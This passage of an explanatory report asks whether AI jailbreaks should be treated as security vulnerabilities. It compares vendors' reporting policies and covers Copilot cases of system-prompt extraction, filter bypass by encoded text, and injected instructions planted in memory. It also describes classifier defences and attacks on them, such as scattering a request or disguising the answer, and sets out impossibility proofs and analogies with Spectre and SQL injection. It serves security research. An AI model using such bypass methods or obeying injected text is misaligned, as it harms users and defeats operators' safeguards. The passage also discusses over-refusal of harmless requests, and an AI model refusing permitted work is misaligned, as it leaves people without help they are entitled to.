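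| Body | Where a jailbreak falls | Where to report one | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Part of prompt injection, the top-ranked risk | None; reference list | Not applicable |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique with its own entry | None; reference list | Not applicable |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A direct prompting attack, usually for misuse | None; reference list | Not applicable |
| CWE | Partly covered by entry 1427, on building prompts | None; reference list | Not applicable |
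| CVE Program | No category; general rules apply | The assigner whose remit fits the product | Behaviour without a security impact |
| Microsoft | Content issue, with no severity rating | Security portal, under "AI derived harm" | From Copilot bounties: content issues, and prompt injection affecting only the attacker |
| Google | Content issue | Feedback tools inside each product | From the AI reward programme: jailbreaks, prompt injections, alignment issues |
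| OpenAI | Model safety issue | Private programme for universal biology jailbreaks | From CVE assignment and the public safety programme: jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Depends on the subject | Open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; admission-only programme for weapons | From the open channel: jailbreaks on other subjects |
| Meta | Content issue | No dedicated route | From vulnerability reports: jailbreaks and content issues |
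| SpaceXAI | Model issue | Safety email address | From the bounty programme: model issues |

The four reference lists include jailbreaks but don't take reports of them, while the companies take vulnerability reports but mostly reject jailbreaks. A framework's publisher can add an attack to a list with little work, and readers benefit from the warning. A company that accepts a type of report has to pay people to check each one, and is under some pressure to fix whatever they confirm. The coordinator CERT/CC is unusual in having both accepted a report of jailbreaks and published a note on two of them.

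### John Russell's four Copilot reports

In January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell wrote publicly that he had found four security problems in Microsoft Copilot. According to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026), Microsoft had closed his cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

Russell got Copilot to reveal its system prompt through both direct and indirect prompt injection, which seem to be two of the four problems. The third was that he could get around Copilot's block on uploading certain file types. He encoded a forbidden file as plain text, pasted it in and rebuilt it inside his session, where Copilot could work on it. The fourth was that he could run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

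None of these is strictly a jailbreak, because Russell wasn't seeking forbidden content such as weapons instructions. The upload trick is close to one, though, because a user working in his own session got around a restriction Microsoft had placed on users with cleverly prepared text.

TecnetOne, a security company that reviewed the dispute, reports that Microsoft assessed the findings against its bug bar and concluded that they crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave Russell no unauthorised data or extra privileges. Microsoft had already published the rule it applied to the system prompt finding. In the upload finding, the file and the session were both Russell's, so it is hard to identify a victim.

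Russell's best evidence was that Anthropic's Claude refused all of the same methods when he tried them. He was answering practitioners who had said that his findings only showed a known limitation of language models, which can't reliably separate instructions from data. He argued that if a competitor's model refuses the same inputs, the fault must lie in how Microsoft checks what goes into Copilot.

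That is a good but incomplete reply to those practitioners, because a model that refuses one set of inputs may accept a reworded set. It doesn't answer Microsoft, whose test depends on whether an attacker crossed a boundary or hurt someone. A filter can be much worse than a competitor's without either happening. The comparison also soon became harder to interpret. HackingPassion notes that on 7 January Microsoft made Claude models available by default in Copilot for most business customers, so Copilot's behaviour may now depend on which company's model answers.

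Other practitioners were divided. One described a Word document with hidden instructions that made Copilot behave erratically and crash when it read the file. This case is more worrying than Russell's because someone other than the document's author may open it. But a crash alone would probably not earn a bounty from Microsoft, which lists denial-of-service attacks as out of scope.

OWASP's guidance, as TecnetOne summarises it, mostly supports Microsoft on the system prompt. Exposing a system prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself, and attackers can often infer its rules from the model's responses. Exposure becomes serious if the prompt contains sensitive data or the application relies on it to enforce security. Neither TecnetOne nor HackingPassion mentions any secret in the prompt that Russell extracted.

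Other Copilot cases help show what Microsoft treats as a vulnerability. The security company Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026, about a week after Russell went public. A victim who clicked on a prepared link would open Copilot with the attacker's instructions already filled in, and Copilot would then send the attacker personal information such as the names of recently opened files. A safeguard blocked the first attempt to send data out, but not a repeat of it. As in Russell's case, someone had used text to get past a restriction, but here the data belonged to somebody else. HackingPassion adds that EchoLeak, an earlier Copilot flaw that an attacker could exploit by email without any click, received a CVE identifier and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*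 describes a more recent Varonis finding, in which a web page planted instructions in a victim's permanent Copilot memory, where they would survive a change of password.

The second case suggests that Microsoft considers more than harm to other users. Researchers at Eye Security obtained root access (full administrator rights) inside the container that Copilot uses to run code. They found no interesting files and no way out of the container, and concluded that they had gained "absolutely nothing". Microsoft still treated the problem as a moderate-severity vulnerability and fixed it.

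Russell had also run commands in Copilot's isolated environment, and Microsoft closed his report. The most likely explanation is that Eye Security's team gained privileges that the software was supposed to withhold, while Russell, by Microsoft's account, gained none. In Bargury's terms, Eye Security crossed a hard boundary, meaning one that software enforces. Microsoft seems to treat that as a vulnerability even if the attacker finds nothing after crossing it.

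Microsoft's decisions therefore look reasonably consistent, but they imply that customers shouldn't count on the upload filter to keep dangerous files out of Copilot. If getting round the filter isn't a security failure, then the filter isn't a security control. TecnetOne similarly advises never relying on prompts or internal restrictions as defences. By the same reasoning, a developer that doesn't treat jailbreaks as security failures can't reasonably present its model's refusals as security against people who want weapons.

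### The vendors' reasons and how critics read them

Google has explained its reasoning more fully than most companies. It told researchers that a vulnerability reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because the programme exists to bring in security and abuse problems quickly. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, add a practical reason. Feedback tools inside Google's products record details, such as the user's context and the model version, that safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

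Those details are necessary, but collecting them doesn't require a separate route. Microsoft needs them too, and its Copilot programme asks researchers to type a command that displays the conversation's identifier and include it in their report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools and found them badly suited to serious reports. They could give a response a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, or say that the model had taken a harmful action, but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. Google also had a form for legal complaints, which included a warning that submitting it didn't guarantee any action. Neither tool let them describe the jailbreak method. This matters most for a universal jailbreak, because the finding is the method rather than any single answer it produces. Google's staff could perhaps work out the method from the conversation, but they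 would first have to find that conversation among all the others that got a thumbs-down.

Google's other reason is that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI appears to take a similar view, since its safety programme considers reports outside its listed categories only if they involve a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Adding a missing check to Quillbook would be a discrete step, but giving a model more safety training may not be. OWASP partly supports Google's position, saying that preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree and are more hopeful about quick fixes.

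Even if Google is right about how long a fix takes, that doesn't justify refusing the report, because Google can accept it without promising a quick fix. Microsoft's Copilot programme generally doesn't pay for types of vulnerability that the company is already trying to mitigate broadly, but Microsoft says it is happy to receive every submission.

The vendors could make a better argument based on expertise. A security engineer can confirm in a few minutes that Quillbook displays other people's invoices, but needs a chemist to judge whether a synthesis would work and whether the model provided anything beyond the published literature. That would justify sending jailbreak reports to a different team, as Microsoft's content track may do, as long as that team exists and responds to reports.

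Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies ignore jailbreak reports to limit their legal liability. They cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A company that never acknowledges a jailbreak report has less of a record. As evidence that the industry worries about liability, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it under public criticism. This shows that OpenAI thinks about liability, as any large company would, but not that it or anyone else ignores reports for that reason. SpaceXAI's silence could equally come from a small or disorganised safety team, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't rule that out.

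Their comparison of Anthropic's two programmes is more persuasive. They attribute the cyber channel's more open terms to outside pressure, since Anthropic set the channel up after the US government intervened over Fable 5. Anthropic could reply that a working jailbreak for biological weapons is more dangerous to share and needs tighter handling. That would be a good reason to keep such reports secret, but a poor one for giving a stranger who has already found such a jailbreak no way to report it.

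## Can a refusal failure be patched?

A developer can usually stop a particular jailbreak from working. But unlike a patch for a bug in ordinary software, the available repairs don't remove the underlying weakness, and they are much harder to verify.

Quillbook's maker fixed its invoice bug by adding one check that every invoice request must pass. A programmer can read the new code and see that no invoice number gets past it. The maker can also run the researcher's attack as an automatic test before every release, which guards against reintroducing the bug, as Apple did with a kernel bug it had already fixed. Patches for ordinary software sometimes fail, but someone can usually identify the faulty line.

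A chatbot refuses to explain a nerve agent because training adjusted a huge number of its parameters together, so no single line of code produces the refusal. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the model further, update its safety classifier, or watch for people who use the jailbreak and close their accounts.

### Training, filtering and banning

To train the model further, the developer collects conversations in which the jailbreak worked, pairs them with the refusals the model should have given, and continues training on these examples. This changes the odds of refusal for many requests, including some that nobody meant to affect, so the developer has to test the whole model again. That probably makes further training the slowest of the repairs, and big improvements tend to arrive with new models. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra, for example, it reran jailbreaks from earlier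 rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked. Such a test resembles Quillbook's automatic one, but it covers only the jailbreaks that are rerun, and nobody can tell from reading the parameters whether a reworded version would succeed.

A developer can update a classifier without changing the model. The developer has a language model write many variants of the reported jailbreak, mixes these with harmless requests, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. It then sets the blocking threshold and deploys the new version. This can take weeks or less. After Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* But the underlying model may be as likely to comply as before, so any jailbreak that the classifier misses can still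 work.

In monitoring, staff or automated systems check past conversations for signs of misuse, and the company restricts or closes the accounts involved without changing the model or the classifier. OpenAI uses this kind of "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside refusals and classifiers, and it has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. A ban takes effect immediately, and someone who reviews a whole account may notice a user splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts. But the user already has the answers by then, the jailbreak still works for everyone else, and the banned user may be able to open another account.

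### What a classifier can learn from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was a fairly early test of repairing jailbreaks quickly instead of trying to prevent them all. The researchers gave each defence a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers used these to update five kinds of defence for three models, including GPT-4o.

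The best defence was a retrained input classifier. After training on one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of unseen variants, such as the same trick with a different code for hiding the request, by a factor of more than 15. The researchers adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, so most of the gain came from better recognition of attacks rather than from blocking more requests overall.

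This is good evidence that a report of one jailbreak can help a company block similar ones. The drop from 240 to 15 shows how much protection a small change to the attack can undo. The new variants were fixed in advance, but a real attacker could try several against the updated classifier and keep whichever worked. The study also assumed that the company could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is easier for some kinds of harm than others.

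### The classifiers that Anthropic built next

The prototype classifiers that resisted human attackers so well in Anthropic's 2025 contest refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues tested the later, more usable version only with automated attacks.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked that design further and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a longer text so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to an output classifier that hadn't seen the question.

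The team's remedy was to have one classifier read the answer together with the question. This made attacks harder but cost 50% more computation, so they put a cheaper classifier in front to decide which conversations needed a closer look. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. Because the model has already done most of the work, the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their two scores:

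$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The researchers paid people to try to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They classed a break as "high-risk" when one technique got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk breaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
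|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody got all eight answers. One break is too few to show that this system is harder to beat than the others, since it could have had several more by chance. The reduction in cost is much clearer, and it matters because a company is more likely to keep a cheap safeguard switched on and apply it to more subjects.

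Participants in the paid contest also missed some jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems".

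An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. That is a serious loss for someone who can't tell a correct synthesis from a wrong one. However, the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

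### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures progress partly by how long its own experts need to break a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Davies's team broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the later one. Despite this progress, the team had broken every model it had tried.

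Davies attributes the improvement to companies' work on safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to smarter models. In a public contest that his institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. His explanation also fits the differences within a single model, which took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects, presumably because its developer had concentrated on biology. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

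Davies says these times are rough, and they don't show how long an outsider would need. OpenAI has given AISI's testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off certain protections so that they could test others separately. An outsider would have none of this. But an outsider who finds a working jailbreak on a forum can use it immediately, because the seven hours were spent discovering it. So the speed of repair matters even when discovery is slow.

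In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI, a national testing body with OpenAI's cooperation, couldn't confirm that the final version held up, because the version it received had a configuration problem. With Quillbook, by contrast, the researcher could check the fix by changing one number in a web address.

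### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Developers often test a defence against a list of old jailbreaks and report that almost none of them work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests are misleading, because a real attacker will study the defence and adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, each with a method suited to it. One method repeatedly rewrote a prompt and kept the most successful versions. Another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they worked. More than 500 people also competed online to find attacks.

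All 12 defences failed, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence, which trained a model to resist hostile instructions, had let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but let through 96% of the adapted ones. In a subset of the tests that compared human attackers with the automatic rewriting method, the method succeeded 69% of the time and the people, taken together, succeeded every time.

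Most of these defences were built to stop prompt injection, but the two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better. One added an optimised instruction to the model's prompt, and attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time. The other, Circuit Breakers, trained the model against known attacks and failed every time.

The study also included four filters, which come closest to the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. But the attackers could see each filter's confidence score after every attempt and use it to judge whether they were getting closer. A chatbot's customers normally can't see these scores. Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited" because they stop unsophisticated attackers. The researchers didn't test Anthropic's classifiers, and they gave the attackers plenty of computing power because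 they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a test that uses only old attacks, but weaker evidence about how long a well-funded company's safeguards would hold.

### How current models do

Recent models resist jailbreaks better than those of a year or two ago, at least on the subjects that developers care most about. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits the gain to new training techniques.

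Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives independent figures for November 2026. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances were 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public contest Gray Swan held that month, success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

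An attacker can try many times. If each try had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 tries would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal and the company may notice repeated attempts. These percentages also aren't comparable to the single break in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's classifiers, because that count included a break only if one technique worked on most of eight questions.

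A newer model can also be easier to break than an older one. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, on topics from copyright to child safety. He used automated attacks and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed the answer was harmful. The two kinds of attack he ran on all three models had success rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1.

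Fable 5.1 did especially badly against prompts that persuasively reframe a request, without any trial and error. These worked 7.63% of the time, compared with 0.42% for Fable 5. Part of the difference may be because Franco used a newer language model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1. Still, a repair in one version may not carry over to the next.

The same study contains some of the best evidence that fixes for old jailbreaks do last. Franco also tried fixed templates, including role-play in the style of "Do Anything Now", almost 47,000 times each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. In 2023, the average shared jailbreak prompt worked on ChatGPT more than two-thirds of the time.

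### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several researchers have tried to prove that no repair can be complete. Their results are often cited together, but they concern different safeguards and rest on different assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the model alone, without a classifier. They treat it as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

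$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before anyone types a prompt. Safety training makes it small, but Wolf and colleagues assume it stays above zero. They also assume the two parts produce text that is different enough to tell apart. Each sentence typical of the bad part is then evidence that the bad part is producing the text, and because the model continues text in the manner of what came before, it shifts towards the bad part. The number $\beta$ is a lower bound on the average evidence each such sentence provides.

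Under these assumptions, they prove that some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as its bad part. If $\epsilon$ is how close the attacker wants to get, the prompt needs about this many sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, even a large reduction in it adds only a few sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. Experiments with Meta's Llama models gave possible values of 5 to 20 for $\beta$ and 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$. With $\beta$ at 5, $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the attacker needs a little over four sentences. If the developer then makes the bad part a million times less likely, the attacker needs about seven. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training may even raise $\beta$, which would shorten the prompt.

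The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely, and it doesn't cover a separate classifier that detects several sentences of bad behaviour and stops the conversation. A strict enough limit on prompt length would block the attack.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that are separate from the model. Their main result is a proof that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that harmless prompts are varied enough and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic device that is quick to make but slow to solve, with no shortcut. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve it and follow the instructions, but the filter can't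 even tell that the prompt contains a puzzle.

The theorem shows only that some models have this weakness. Ball and colleagues construct one for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people considered a theoretical curiosity before thieves used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. That is a fair reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that GPT-6 or Claude has the same weakness. The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic's probe reads that activity, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though that doesn't make the probe unbreakable.

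Their second result concerns filters that read the model's answers. If harm is hard enough to judge, even a filter that runs for longer than the model may be unable to recognise harmful answers. They note that such a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A plainly written synthesis of a nerve agent is probably closer to the easy case, while their own example, a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, is closer to the hard one.

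The best known of these results is from Vassilev (2025), the NIST scientist whose taxonomy lists misuse as an attacker's goal. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

Vassilev imagines a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He considers statements about forbidden prompts of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than $n$". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text, but only finitely many programs of length $n$ or less. The statement must therefore be true of some forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find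 such a prompt and output it. For large $n$, this program would be shorter than $n$, which contradicts the statement. So when $n$ is large, the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

From this, Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any set of guardrails, but that doesn't strictly follow from the theorem. The checker can't verify a statement about how short a program could produce the prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without verifying that statement. A filter that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak, so a proof that no filter can be perfect has to require the filter to let harmless requests through. Vassilev's theorem lacks this requirement, which Ball and colleagues include. His conclusion may well be right in practice, but the better evidence for it is that testers keep getting past guardrails.

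### Why existence doesn't settle cost

Even if Vassilev is right that no finite set of guardrails stops every prompt, finding a working prompt could take ten minutes or ten years. Similarly, every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but at one try per second, testing every combination takes less than three hours on a four-digit lock and over 300 years on a ten-digit lock.

Vassilev accepts this. His proof gives attackers no method for building jailbreaks, and he thinks that adding rules as people discover new attacks makes jailbreaking harder. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he says the aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constantly searching for new jailbreaks, updating continuously, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's 2025 classifier work, similarly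 describes the question as how much effort a jailbreak would take, in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*.

The lock comparison is too generous to the defenders, because a lock has a known number of combinations, whereas nobody has shown that a jailbreak requires any minimum amount of work. Seven hours is how long one team took, and a new technique could suddenly shorten that. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish codes that current technology can't break from defences that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. The classifiers have so far made attacks take much more work, but on present evidence they belong in the second group.

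### What a lower threshold costs

Repairs can also block harmless requests from ordinary users. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts seeking help with weapons. Its classifier gives every request a score between 0 and 1, and the company blocks anything above 0.9. This blocks 90 of the 100 attempts, along with 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 500 a day.

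A new jailbreak then appears in the news, and the company lowers the threshold to 0.6. The classifier now catches 97 attempts but wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless requests, about 4,000 a day. The change stops seven more dangerous requests but blocks 3,500 more harmless ones, or 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one. These numbers are invented, though the false-positive rates are close to those in Anthropic's two studies.

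The lower threshold also makes bans harder to justify. At 0.9, about 85% of the blocked requests are harmless, and at 0.6 about 98% are. A company that closed an account after every block would mostly be banning innocent customers, so a person or another system has to review the requests first. Anthropic's newer system runs a second check before blocking anything. Its probe can flag 5.5% of traffic, which would be 55,000 requests a day for the imaginary chatbot, because flagged requests only go to the second check.

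The harmless requests that get blocked come disproportionately from chemists, nurses and security researchers, whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. One writer reported in Resilient Cyber that he was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when its classifier switched him to an older model.

A test that counts only refusals would not penalize a model for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that also gives credit for answering harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

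Better training can reduce both unsafe responses and refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, but that improvement came with a new model. A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak can't train a new model over a weekend. In the meantime, it can lower the threshold for refusing requests and accept complaints from users whose harmless requests are refused.

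## Are jailbreaks more like Spectre or like SQL injection?

Spectre and SQL injection are older security problems that, like jailbreaks, came from how people designed systems, and security teams still treated both as vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks are more like Spectre, mainly because SQL injection has a complete fix. But Spectre breaks a much more precise rule than a jailbreak does, and defending against jailbreaks day to day may have more in common with filtering spam.

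### How Spectre works

Spectre is a family of attacks on computer processors that researchers made public in January 2018. A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from memory. While it waits, it guesses which way the program will go and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the work and returns to a saved checkpoint. Engineers call this speculative execution, and it makes computers much faster. They had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the processor threw the results away.

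*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the discarded work leaves traces. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 items and checks that any position a user asks for is within the list. An attacker asks for valid positions many times, so the processor starts predicting that the check will pass. The attacker then asks for a position far outside the list, where the program keeps a password.

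While the processor waits for the list's length, it proceeds as if the request were valid and reads one letter of the password, say "S", which computers store as the number 83. The program's next step uses that number to look up an entry in a second table, so the processor also fetches entry 83. Once the length arrives, the processor cancels this work because the request was invalid, but entry 83 stays in the cache, a small and very fast memory. The attacker times how long each entry takes to read, finds that entry 83 is unusually quick, and learns that the letter is "S". Repeating this reveals the rest of the password.

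The researchers made the attack work on chips from several makers, and they also wrote a version in JavaScript, which web pages run in a visitor's browser. None of these chips was malfunctioning. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, calls the weaknesses "fundamental design flaws" rather than processor bugs.

The industry treated the Spectre variants as vulnerabilities even though the processors were working as intended. The two original variants, which exploit a processor's guesses about whether a check will pass and about where a program will jump next, received the identifiers CVE-2017-5753 and CVE-2017-5715. Later variants got their own, such as CVE-2018-3639, and *Penetrating Shields* (2023) describes "a plethora" of speculative execution attacks. This history weakens one argument for leaving jailbreaks out of the CVE catalogue. NVIDIA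 objects that a jailbroken model is only applying its parameters as trained, and Bargury argues that a bypass is the system working as intended.

Repairs for Spectre have been partial and have reduced performance. Software can include instructions that stop the processor from guessing, but Kocher and colleagues warned that putting one after every decision point would "severely degrade performance". Protecting only the sensitive parts of a program isn't enough, because an attacker can use other code in the same program. The researchers called all these measures stop-gaps and said that sound solutions would need new processor designs. Google's engineers eventually stopped relying on software to prevent leaks within a single process (a running program with its own memory) and redesigned the Chrome browser's security around keeping untrusted code in separate processes.

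### Where jailbreaks differ from Spectre

*The Spectre of AI*, a blog post from the browser maker Ulaa, compares prompt injection to Spectre. Processors are fast because they guess ahead, and language models are useful because they respond to whatever text they read, so in both cases removing the weakness would remove the benefit. Ulaa says processors would lose 20–40% of their performance if they didn't guess ahead, but gives no source for the figure. It recommends building around the weakness, for example by denying an email assistant access to the user's bank account.

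Much of this applies to jailbreaks too. Jailbreaks exploit a chatbot's ability to play a character, follow unusual instructions and read obscure codes, all of which make it more useful. The variants of both attacks have no obvious end. Kocher and colleagues thought that "virtually any observable effect" of discarded work could leak secrets, and people can reword a jailbreak indefinitely. Partial fixes also have drawbacks, which for jailbreaks are extra computing and more refusals of harmless requests.

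The biggest difference is that Spectre breaks an exact rule, that one program must not read another's memory without permission. Anyone can test whether a program has broken it. The example code that Kocher and colleagues published stores a secret sentence in memory and tries to recover it through the leak. If the sentence appears on the screen, the attack has worked, and nobody has to judge how harmful the sentence is. A refusal policy usually depends on meaning, so two competent testers can disagree about whether a jailbreak has broken it.

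This also affects what a permanent solution would look like. Kocher and colleagues could at least outline one for chip designers, who would specify what information a processor may leak and then build processors that comply. A model's developer can't yet write the equivalent specification.

### How SQL injection works and why it has a fix

Suppose Quillbook, the imaginary billing program, has a search box for customers' names. The program builds its database command by pasting whatever the visitor types into a template:

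`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '[name]'`

A visitor who types "Chen" gets Chen's invoices. An attacker types a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then adds a condition that is always true. The database receives a single line of text with nothing marking which part the attacker typed, so it runs the whole line and returns everybody's invoices.

The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap where the customer's name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it treats the attacker's text only as a name and finds no matching customer. This works for any text the attacker could type, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

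Security people therefore keep records at two levels. The Common Weakness Enumeration has one entry for SQL injection, CWE-89, and each program with that flaw can get its own CVE identifier. The CVE identifiers are useful because each points to specific code that its maker can fix.

In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) compare jailbreaks to memory corruption, in which an attacker's input overwrites parts of a program's memory that it should never reach. Errors in handling memory account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Decades of defences for older languages such as C haven't stopped them, and the lasting remedies are to prove the code correct or to switch to a language such as Rust that prevents the mistake. Williams-King and colleagues think developers who patch jailbreaks one at a time are repeating the C programmers'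 experience, and should look for designs that are secure from the start. That is sensible advice, but chatbots have no established equivalent of Rust.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested in 2023 that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, warned against comparing the two in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, arguing that the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a fix that may never come.

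His example is a recruiter who asks a model to score candidates' CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in her CV telling the model to approve her for interview, and the model does so. As in SQL injection, the system has treated data as an instruction. But a database handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to give some text priority, or mark the CV as data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

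Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) had made a similar point by comparing language models to old telephone networks, which mixed control signals with callers' voices until engineers separated the two. Engineers can't do the same for a language model, because the product is meant to change its behaviour in response to its input.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) takes the opposite view, that prompt injection "closely mirrors" SQL injection in structure and in how the attack proceeds. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't address David C's main concern, which is how to fix the vulnerability. Neither does NVIDIA's comparison of a model to a database. A programmer who leaves a database open to SQL injection has ignored a complete fix, but no such fix is available to programmers who build on language models.

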